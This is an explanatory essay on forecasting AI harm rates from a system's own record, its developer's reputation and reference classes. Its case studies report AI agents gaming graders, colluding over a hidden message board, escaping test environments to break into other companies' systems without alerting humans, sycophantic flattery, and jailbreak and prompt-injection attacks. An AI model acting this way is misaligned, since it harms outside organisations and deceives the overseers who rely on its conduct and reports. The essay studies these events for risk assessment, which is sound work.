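# Forecasting an AI system's future risk from its own conduct and from its developer's reputation

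## Two kinds of evidence about what a system will do

Forecasting an AI system's risk means estimating how often it will do a defined kind of harm over some future period of use. A forecaster can reason from what the system has done, or from what similar systems have done, including its developer's earlier products. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers studied both ways of reasoning long before AI systems existed, and most of the basic ideas come from their work.

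A hypothetical firm must decide whether to give an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, access to its files and payment systems. The agent completed 400 tasks in a trial without an incident. But its developer has a poor reputation because the developer's earlier agents deleted customers' files and the company was slow to admit it. The trial results are a reason to grant access, while the developer's history is a reason to refuse.

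To compare the two, the firm must first decide what to count. A harm event is the kind of harmful act or outcome whose future frequency the firm wants to forecast, such as an unauthorised deletion or payment. Exposure is the amount of use over which the firm counts harm events. It is measured here in tasks, but might be measured in conversations for a chatbot or miles for a driverless car. The agent's conduct record is what people have observed it do, in tests and in use, relative to its exposure. For example, "no harm events in 400 tasks" is a conduct record, but "no incidents so far" is uninformative because it omits the exposure.

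A reference class is a group of cases whose past frequency the forecaster uses to estimate a new case, and the base rate is how often the harm event occurs per unit of exposure in that class. If comparable agents have together caused 600 harm events in 2 million tasks, the base rate is 0.3 per 1,000 tasks. Developer reputation is less precise. It is what people believe about a company's systems based on its policies, ratings, past models and handling of incidents. Part of it is a base rate that nobody has written down, since the company's earlier agents did harm at some frequency that someone could count, and the rest is impression.

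A good forecast has two separate virtues. Calibration is agreement between forecast frequencies and the frequencies that follow. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the usual formal version: for every score r,

P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r

where s is the forecast and Y = 1 means that the event happens. Among all the agents to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of a harm event within a year, about one in ten will cause one. Discrimination is how well the forecast ranks riskier cases above safer ones. A forecaster can have either without the other. Suppose that 10 agents out of 100 will cause harm within the year. Someone who gives every agent 10% is perfectly calibrated and of no use to a buyer choosing among them. Someone who gives 60% to the ten bad agents and 50% to the other ninety ranks them perfectly and overstates the danger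 about fivefold. A firm choosing between two agents mostly needs discrimination; a firm deciding whether to admit any agent at all needs calibration.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the plot, style and author are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. They thought this neglect of distributional information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

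Their explanation is partly arithmetical. Someone who plans a building by looking only at that project considers each possible delay (a late delivery, a strike, bad weather) and correctly judges it unlikely. But if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 40% chance that at least one will occur, and people are bad at combining small chances intuitively. An engineer who checks an AI agent's safeguards one at a time can make the same mistake. The 1977 report's remedy is to look at how long similar projects usually take, which accounts for all the problems at once, including those nobody thought of.

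The report called these the internal and external approaches. They are now known as the inside view and the outside view. In McKinsey's interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*, the management scholar Dan Lovallo dates these names to his work with Kahneman around 1993. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, their paper from that year, traces over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view, in which people anchor on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past.

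Their best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was leading a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, Fox answered that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years, but he had not connected it to that estimate. According to the passage of the 1993 paper reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, everyone in the room was a professional in the logic of forecasting, and nobody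 disputed the relevance of Fox's figures. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years.

The story is weak evidence, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this one case a fluke. His more modest argument for the outside view is that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. It gives a baseline prediction, which is the estimate one would make knowing only the category. The forecaster then adjusts that baseline for the details of the case. For example, a forecaster estimating the height of a woman in New York would start from the average for women in the city, and raise the estimate on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

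So the imaginary firm would start with the harm rate of comparable agents and adjust it for the trial. It may object that its agent is too new to have comparable predecessors. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems have none, such as forecasting in the 1970s how much nuclear energy would be demanded in 2000. But they also observed that knowing a case closely makes it seem more unusual than it is, and that changing the units can reveal a class of comparable cases. For example, the costs of development projects in different technologies can't be sensibly compared, but their percentage overruns can be compared well enough. Harm events per thousand tasks may allow the same kind of comparison between agents that have little else in common. The 1977 report offered its corrective procedures as suggestions and did not systematically evaluate them, so it was not yet clear how much they improved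 forecasts.

### Base-rate neglect and the taxicab problem

The adjustment from baseline to particular case can be calculated exactly, and the standard exercise for it concerns a hit-and-run accident. In the version in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab in the accident was blue. Under the same night-time conditions, the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

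In 100 such accidents, with cabs involved in proportion to their numbers, 15 would involve a blue cab, and the witness would call 12 of these blue. The other 85 would involve a green cab, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of these blue. Of the witness's 29 reports of a blue cab, 12 would be right, so the chance that the cab was blue is 12/29, or 41%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds, since multiplying the starting odds of 15 to 85 by the strength of the evidence, 80 to 20, gives 12 to 17. The witness is fairly reliable, but the cab was probably green because the starting odds favor green more strongly than the witness's report favors blue.

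Most people answer 80%, which is the witness's reliability, and ignore the base rate, although nearly all of them answer 15% when there is no witness in the story. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and Tversky and Kahneman show that experts do it too. They cite an experiment in which Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. Almost half of them said that a person with a positive result had a 95% chance of being ill. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2%, because in 1,000 people the test is positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are not. An alarm for rare misconduct by AI agents has the same structure, and people who interpret it can be wrong by the same factor.

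One variant comes close to the firm's problem. Instead of giving the number of cabs, Tversky and Kahneman said that the two companies are about equal in size but green cabs account for 85% of cab accidents. The correct answer is still 41%. This time the median answer was 60%, so people did use the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that an accident rate suggests a cause. People infer that Green's drivers are reckless, which reflects on any green cab, whereas the number of green cabs seems to have no bearing on this one. Specificity also matters. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with the news that the cab had an intercom, a device four times as common in one fleet as in the other, the median answer was 48%, close to correct.

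A developer's bad reputation is a causal base rate in this sense, because careless engineering would explain the earlier accidents and plausibly affect the next product. If the cab results carry over to software, which these experiments didn't test, the firm will give some weight to the developer's reputation and very little to the simple frequency of harm among comparable agents. It will probably still give the trial too much weight, as the people who answered 60% did with the witness.

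### The reference class problem

The cab problem is easy in one respect because it specifies which class to use, which real cases seldom do. Any single case belongs to many groups, the event has a different frequency in each, and nothing in the data shows which group is the right one. John Venn raised this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the problem of the reference class.

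*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the reference class problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The crowd included 10 Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (These particular counts show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer was both. Had eleven people paid, the conflict would remain.) Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because a class of people exactly like Alfred contains only Alfred. The forecaster has to balance the similarity of a class's members against their number, and there are many ways to do that.

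Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every theory of probability meant to guide belief, not just those that define probability as frequency. Hu finds the same problem in calibration. A safety score for AI agents might be calibrated for each developer's agents but badly wrong for agents with access to payments. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, since one can always define a group made up of an imperfect predictor's mistakes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem. It treats a probability as a model's prediction, which depends on the abstraction the model uses to represent the event, so we should expect different descriptions to yield different numbers. This may be right about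 what probabilities are, but the firm still has to choose a description.

Roth and Tolbert offer a more practical method, but it only helps those who make many forecasts. If two models disagree about a large share of cases, those cases form a reference class of their own, and the outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong. An insurer that covers 10,000 agents can correct its forecasts this way, but a firm making a single yes-or-no decision cannot. If the firm's agent performs thousands of tasks, though, the firm can at least test a forecast of harm per task fairly soon.

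Seen in this light, the agent's own record loses its special standing. Its past tasks are one more reference class for its next task, very similar and very small. With invented figures for the other classes, the firm's evidence might look like this:

| Class to which the agent's next task belongs | Tasks | Harm events | Rate per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks by this agent | 400 | 0 | 0 |
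| Tasks by the developer's earlier agents | 50,000 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Tasks by all comparable agents | 2,000,000 | 600 | 0.3 |

Using only the closest class would mean forecasting that the agent will never cause harm, based on just 400 tasks. Using only the largest would mean ignoring who built the agent. Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice for novels. Other books by the same author are the natural comparison, but the new one may be unlike anything that author has written before, while the class of all novels is large but too varied. They recommended a prediction between the class average and the impression of the individual case. The less predictive the impression has proved, the closer the prediction should be to the average. The practical question is how much weight to give each class, which actuaries answer with a credibility formula. Whether it is fair to judge anyone by a group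 is a separate, moral question.

The cab arithmetic gives a first idea of how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. Suppose the firm thinks the agent is equally likely to be as bad as its developer's earlier agents (1.2 harm events per 1,000 tasks) or as good as agents in general (0.3). The chance of 400 clean tasks is 62% at the higher rate (0.9988 to the power of 400) and 89% at the lower rate. The clean trial therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 59%. The witness to the accident favoured blue by a factor of 4. After 4,000 clean tasks, the factor would be about 37 and the firm would be 97% sure of the lower rate, provided the agent behaves in the live payment system as it did in the trial.

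## Deciding which system, which harm and whose conduct

Before counting anything, a forecaster has to define the harm event, how severe it must be to qualify, the exposure, and the period the forecast covers. If the harm event is vague, nobody can check the forecast afterwards.

Suppose someone had said in January 2026 that there was a 10% chance of a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most people would call that serious. But according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, the OpenAI incidents fall below the threshold for the "critical" incidents that California requires AI companies to report. The forecaster could defend saying that a serious incident had happened or that it hadn't, so nobody could score the forecast. A checkable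 version would be "By 31 December 2026, OpenAI or the victim will confirm that an OpenAI agent entered another organisation's computer systems without permission." The July attack makes that true whether or not people consider the attack serious.

The firm considering an AI agent could define its harm event as a payment or deletion that no employee authorised and that costs more than $100 to put right, and have its finance department judge whether one has occurred. The threshold matters because small errors and ruinous ones occur at very different rates. The firm can learn something about $100 mistakes from a trial of 400 tasks but almost nothing about $1 million ones, so it should forecast them separately.

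Converting a rate into a probability then requires the exposure and the period. If agents of this kind cause 0.3 harm events per 1,000 tasks, independently of one another, a firm that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a year has a 26% chance of at least one event that year. With 20,000 tasks a year, it should expect six events, and its chance of a year without any is about 1 in 400. The exposure should include only tasks in which the harm could have happened. If the agent had no access to the payment system during half of the trial, that half provides no evidence about unauthorised payments.

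Some harms are harder to recognise than a missing payment. Researchers often measure a model's misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers and users want, by having a judge (usually another model) score its answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the resulting rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the choice of questions. It also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate could conceal a large shift in one behaviour. A firm worried about deception should therefore count instances of it rather than rely on the overall rate.

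### What the record belongs to

It isn't obvious which system the firm's 400 clean tasks are a record of. It might be the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to a given input. It might be only one dated version, since developers often retrain a model and keep its name. Or it might be the whole product, which includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator adds to every conversation), the tools, the permissions and any filters. We can find out by looking at cases in which one part changed and checking whether the behaviour changed with it.

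A model's name is too loose to identify the system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

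The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By its own count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching the model the previous May, or roughly one every ten weeks. A customer with a year of records on "GPT-4o" therefore had several short records of different models, and might not have known when one replaced another.

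Specifying a dated version of the weights would solve that problem, but a product can change while its weights stay the same. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind Grok, its chatbot on X. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI disabled it after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had mistakenly restored old instructions, including ones not to worry about offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experiment.

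NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI had added it to the system prompt the weekend before and removed it on the Tuesday. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. These explanations are compatible, because the instruction may have brought out behaviour that training had made possible. The same instruction might have had little effect on a different model.

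xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, but PolitiFact judged that the factors experts blamed for the earlier posts would probably persist. Within days users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, xAI changed the prompt and said that a fix to the underlying model was still in the works. This was a different fault from the Hitler posts, so it is only weak evidence that the old problem had survived. But it does show that a new version number is a poor reason to assume a clean slate.

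### Small changes to the weights

Better evidence about weights comes from experiments, where researchers can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the best-known result in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a later account in *Nature*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on examples of computer code with security holes.

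Nature Asia (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in their two controls, which trained the model on secure code and on insecure code framed as educational. So neither further training nor insecure code causes it by itself. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

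Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Larger models showed it more strongly (a correlation of 0.67), and stopping the training early usually avoided it with little loss of performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size across eight models and thirteen sets of training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, the length of the training answers largely determined whether a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

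Brittleness also makes forecasting harder. If a detail as small as the length of the answers can determine whether misbehaviour spreads or disappears, then a model's record before its weights change is a poor guide to its conduct afterwards, and forecasters can't tell from the size of a change how much it will matter.

A developer's repairs deserve the same suspicion. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training examples with harmless ones, retraining the model on good answers, and "inoculation prompting", which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. All three could make a model look fine on standard tests, but when a prompt resembled the original bad training data, the model misbehaved as broadly as an untreated one.

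### When a change shortens or voids the record

These cases support treating the whole product as the thing that has the record, and asking of each change whether it could affect the harm event. A workable rule looks like this:

| What changed | What to do with the earlier record |
|---|---|
| The name or the price | Keep it |
| The weights, by any amount of retraining | Void it as this system's record, and file it with the developer's earlier systems |
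| The system prompt, with the same weights | Shorten it, or void it for harms that the new instructions could encourage |
| A new tool or permission | Void it for harms that the tool makes possible, and keep it for the rest |
| A permission removed or a filter added | Keep it, as an estimate that is probably too high |

The forecaster shortens a record by counting each old task as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the firm's agent did 300 tasks before a change to its system prompt and 100 after. If old tasks count for half, the record is 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 250 tasks, and any harm events among the 300 also count for half. The fraction is a judgement. It should be close to zero when the developer won't say what it changed, since OpenAI itself concluded from the GPT-4o episode that no launch is small.

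The rule applies to bad records as well as good ones, but a developer can't erase a bad record by issuing an update, because the old record still counts as evidence about the developer. Once xAI had removed the faulty instructions, the Hitler posts were weaker evidence about what Grok would do next, but still good evidence about a company that could put such instructions live without noticing. If a developer says that it has fixed a fault, the forecaster should ask for tests under the conditions that first produced it, because *Conditional misalignment* shows that a clean result on generic questions can mean little.

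### The attack on Hugging Face

Dividing the evidence between a system and its developer is much harder when both contributed to the harm, as they did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

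Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a place to leave messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained the answers. About 700 agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

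The reasoning logs also show agents describing the attack as out of scope and unethical, then taking part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% joined it quickly. Some refused and left. None of them alerted a human, and NPR reports that at most six considered it.

The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one harm event or as 700, one for each agent that took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the second count gives a rate between 0.7% and 7% of agents. But the agents recruited one another, so their 700 decisions carry far less information than 700 independent ones would, and a formula that assumes independence would make the forecaster much too confident. Task length also matters. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, and some of these budgets were far larger than any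 in its public products. Hours of work would therefore be a better unit of exposure here than tasks.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Without knowing how many agents ran on each model in total, we can't conclude that the internal model is nineteen times as dangerous.

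### Blaming the models or blaming the company

Security specialists have mostly read the attack as negligence, and much in OpenAI's own account supports that reading. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology agrees that this is primarily a security story and argues that known methods would have prevented the attack, though it adds that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved.

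Many AI safety researchers have read the same events as evidence about the models. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that agents had probed off-limits systems more often as training went on, and that some had earned rewards for it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and on 19 July agents running on a third model, with different later training, used material left from the earlier activity to gain control of part of OpenAI's systems. Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI agents' covert cooperation* reports that Anthropic and Meta then found break-ins by their own models. OpenAI accepts both explanations, but calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents together.

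The explanations are also hard to separate. OpenAI trained the internal model during the weeks when the model could reach an earlier message board and the internet, so weak security may have helped it learn the behaviour, as well as later failing to stop it.

For forecasting, it helps to separate two quantities:

harm rate = rate of attempts × share of attempts that nothing stops

If agents attempt a break-in twice per 1,000 tasks and one attempt in ten succeeds, the harm rate is 0.2 per 1,000. People who blame the models think the attempt rate is too high, while people who blame the company think too many attempts got through. A customer who adopts the model gets its tendency to attempt break-ins but relies on its own security, which may be worse than OpenAI's. The success rate also depends on the model, because a more capable agent will get past more defences. Axios' *AI's agent containment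 problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that, for this reason, better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

The rate of attempts depends on the product as well as the weights. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products. The result is OpenAI's own and comes from experiments that are preliminary, according to the technical report, and "can" suggests that the figure is the best case. If the result holds up, judging the public product by the attack would greatly overstate its danger. A clean record for the public product would also be a poor guide to the same weights under another operator's instructions, because it would understate their danger.

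Each explanation leads to different forecasts:

| Forecast about | If the models' tendencies were mainly to blame | If OpenAI's security was mainly to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The same models | Raise the estimate wherever they do long, difficult tasks, but by less if the usual product instructions are in place | Change it little for a customer with good security of its own |
| OpenAI's next models | Raise it until OpenAI changes its training and tests show the effect | Raise it until OpenAI shows that it has repaired its safeguards |
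| Other firms' models | Raise it for firms that train models in similar ways | Raise it only for firms with similarly weak safeguards |

OpenAI has locked away the internal model's weights, so the practical questions are about GPT-5.6 Sol, successor models and competitors' models. The case for raising the risk estimate for successors is fairly strong under either explanation, because the same company chose the training and the safeguards. The evidence that other firms' models share the tendency is suggestive, but the break-ins at Anthropic and Meta also happened in environments that were supposed to be sealed, so they don't separate the two explanations either.

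Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter because they had no access to the internal model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry would require rerunning the models in similar situations, reading complete transcripts, and ideally removing parts of the training data to see which parts produce the behaviour. If the same models rarely attempted a break-in when their tasks were solvable, forecasters could greatly lower their estimates of the risk in ordinary use. If the models kept trying in a well-sealed environment with ordinary tasks, OpenAI's improved security would be much less reassuring to a customer who has to rely on their own security.

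## Setting a starting estimate from the class of similar systems

Kahneman and Tversky's advice to look at similar cases became a working procedure, called reference class forecasting, largely through Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who studies cost overruns in large construction projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes its three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and compares the new project with that distribution.

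The second step requires a distribution because an average is often not enough to act on. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an example from British rail. If planners estimate a line at £4 billion in the usual way, past overruns imply that they should add £1.6 billion to have an even chance of staying within budget, or £2.7 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%. Likewise, a firm that could not survive a bad year should ask how the worst tenth of comparable AI agents behaved, as well as how the typical one did.

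In the third step the forecaster may adjust the estimate for the particular case, which can let optimism back in. The Hong Kong report advises adjusting only on strong evidence that the project is better or worse than its predecessors. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) adds that an unbiased assessment of the project's own risks should either match the class estimate or come with clear evidence for the difference. An AI company that expects its agent to be ten times safer than comparable agents should be able to explain why.

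The evidence that reference class forecasting improves forecasts is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) claims that the method has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, but also describes work then under way as its first practical use in planning, so the claim can't have rested on a long record there. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) provide better support. They compared several methods on data from real projects and found reference class forecasting the most accurate for both cost and time. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* disputes its accuracy. Britain has required the method for major projects since 2003, but Park (2021) points out in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that its inventors meant it to correct honest mistakes. It offers less protection against people who want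 a low estimate, since they can choose a reference class that produces one.

The choice of class can change the estimate a great deal, even when everyone is honest. Across 258 transport projects in 20 countries, rail projects overran their budgets by 44.7% on average and roads by 20.4%. In Sweden, however, roads typically overran by only 2.7%, and rail projects typically came in slightly under budget. A Swedish railway planner who relied on the international average would ask for far too much money.

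### Choosing a class for an AI system

Suppose the firm's agent runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The firm plans to give it 1,000 tasks a year. These invented rates show how far the choice of class could move its starting estimate:

| Reference class | Harm events per 1,000 tasks | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All deployed models | 0.02 | 2% |
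| Models from the same country | 0.04 | 4% |
| Open-weight models | 0.05 | 5% |
| Models of similar capability | 0.1 | 10% |
| Agents with similar permissions | 0.3 | 26% |

Some of this disagreement disappears when the firm counts only tasks in which the harm could have happened. If only one task in 15 gives a model the chance to delete a file or make a payment, the rate for all deployed models rises from 0.02 to 0.3 per 1,000 relevant tasks, the same as for agents with similar permissions. The firm should therefore make this correction before it chooses a class. For unauthorised deletions and payments, agents with similar permissions are the best starting class, because a system can't cause these harms without the permissions to delete files or make payments.

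Matching systems by capability is a poor guide to some harms, such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent reading it will follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

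All 13 were frontier models, among the most capable available, so a forecaster might well have treated them as one class. Starting from 3.2% would have overstated the risk for Claude about sixfold and understated it for Gemini by more than half. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that robustness did not consistently follow capability. These are also success rates for deliberate attacks, so to turn one into a harm rate, the firm would need to know how often attackers will target its agent.

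### Judging a model by its country

Many buyers use a developer's country to estimate a model's risk, and CAISI's tests of Chinese models offer a way to check that shortcut. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

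Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The measured gaps are large, and his enthusiasm is no reason to doubt them. But they came from one company's models, and the announcement drew a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was harder to hijack than a forecaster who accepted that conclusion would have expected. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, chose the one that worked best on each model in each setting, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones. It also refused most malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak.

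The forecast would have done better on other harms. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting such work either.

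Part of the measured difference may come from how CAISI ran the models. In the security and safeguard tests, it left on the filters that American developers add to their hosted products, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, as a customer who downloaded them would. That comparison is sensible for such a customer, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, which might behave differently.

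A developer's country is most useful for prediction when something about the country plausibly causes the behaviour. Chinese rules restrict what chatbots may say about politics, so it is reasonable to expect censorship from a Chinese model. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese, at rates similar to DeepSeek's. But it was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an English-speaking firm could still go wrong by predicting censorship from the country. In the public competition, the models most and least vulnerable to hijacking were both American. A firm will probably learn more about a model's vulnerability to hijacking from an afternoon of testing than from the developer's country.

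### What the incident databases count

No one publishes harm rates for each class of system. The closest substitutes are two public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its editors review submitted reports, mostly news stories, and group them into incidents, which include alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news stories about AI and sort the events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could.

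Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm have happened, but their entries are awkward to count because one entry can cover several incidents. The OECD monitor has one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for break-ins at three organisations, and another, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), for a break-in at one. AI also writes the summaries, which are not always accurate. The Anthropic entry lists the models' task as "event/anomaly detection", although they were trying to break into computers.

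The larger problem is that neither collection records how much people used the systems. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = harm rate × exposure × share of harm events reported

Suppose agents do 10 million tasks in one year and 50 million in the next, while the share of harm events that reach the news rises from 10% to 25%. If a database adds 100 incidents in the first year and 300 in the second, its yearly count triples even though the harm rate falls by about three-quarters, from 100 to 24 per million tasks.

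The summer of 2026 provides an example of a change in reporting. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents within about a day, the earliest from April. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

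Google's case took longer to emerge. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* says that Google hadn't thought the incidents needed to be disclosed publicly because they did the companies no harm. A chart by date of announcement would show a wave of break-ins from July to September. Many of those announcements came about because companies searched old records and journalists asked questions, so the chart would be weak evidence about whether models were becoming more dangerous during those months.

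### The break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta

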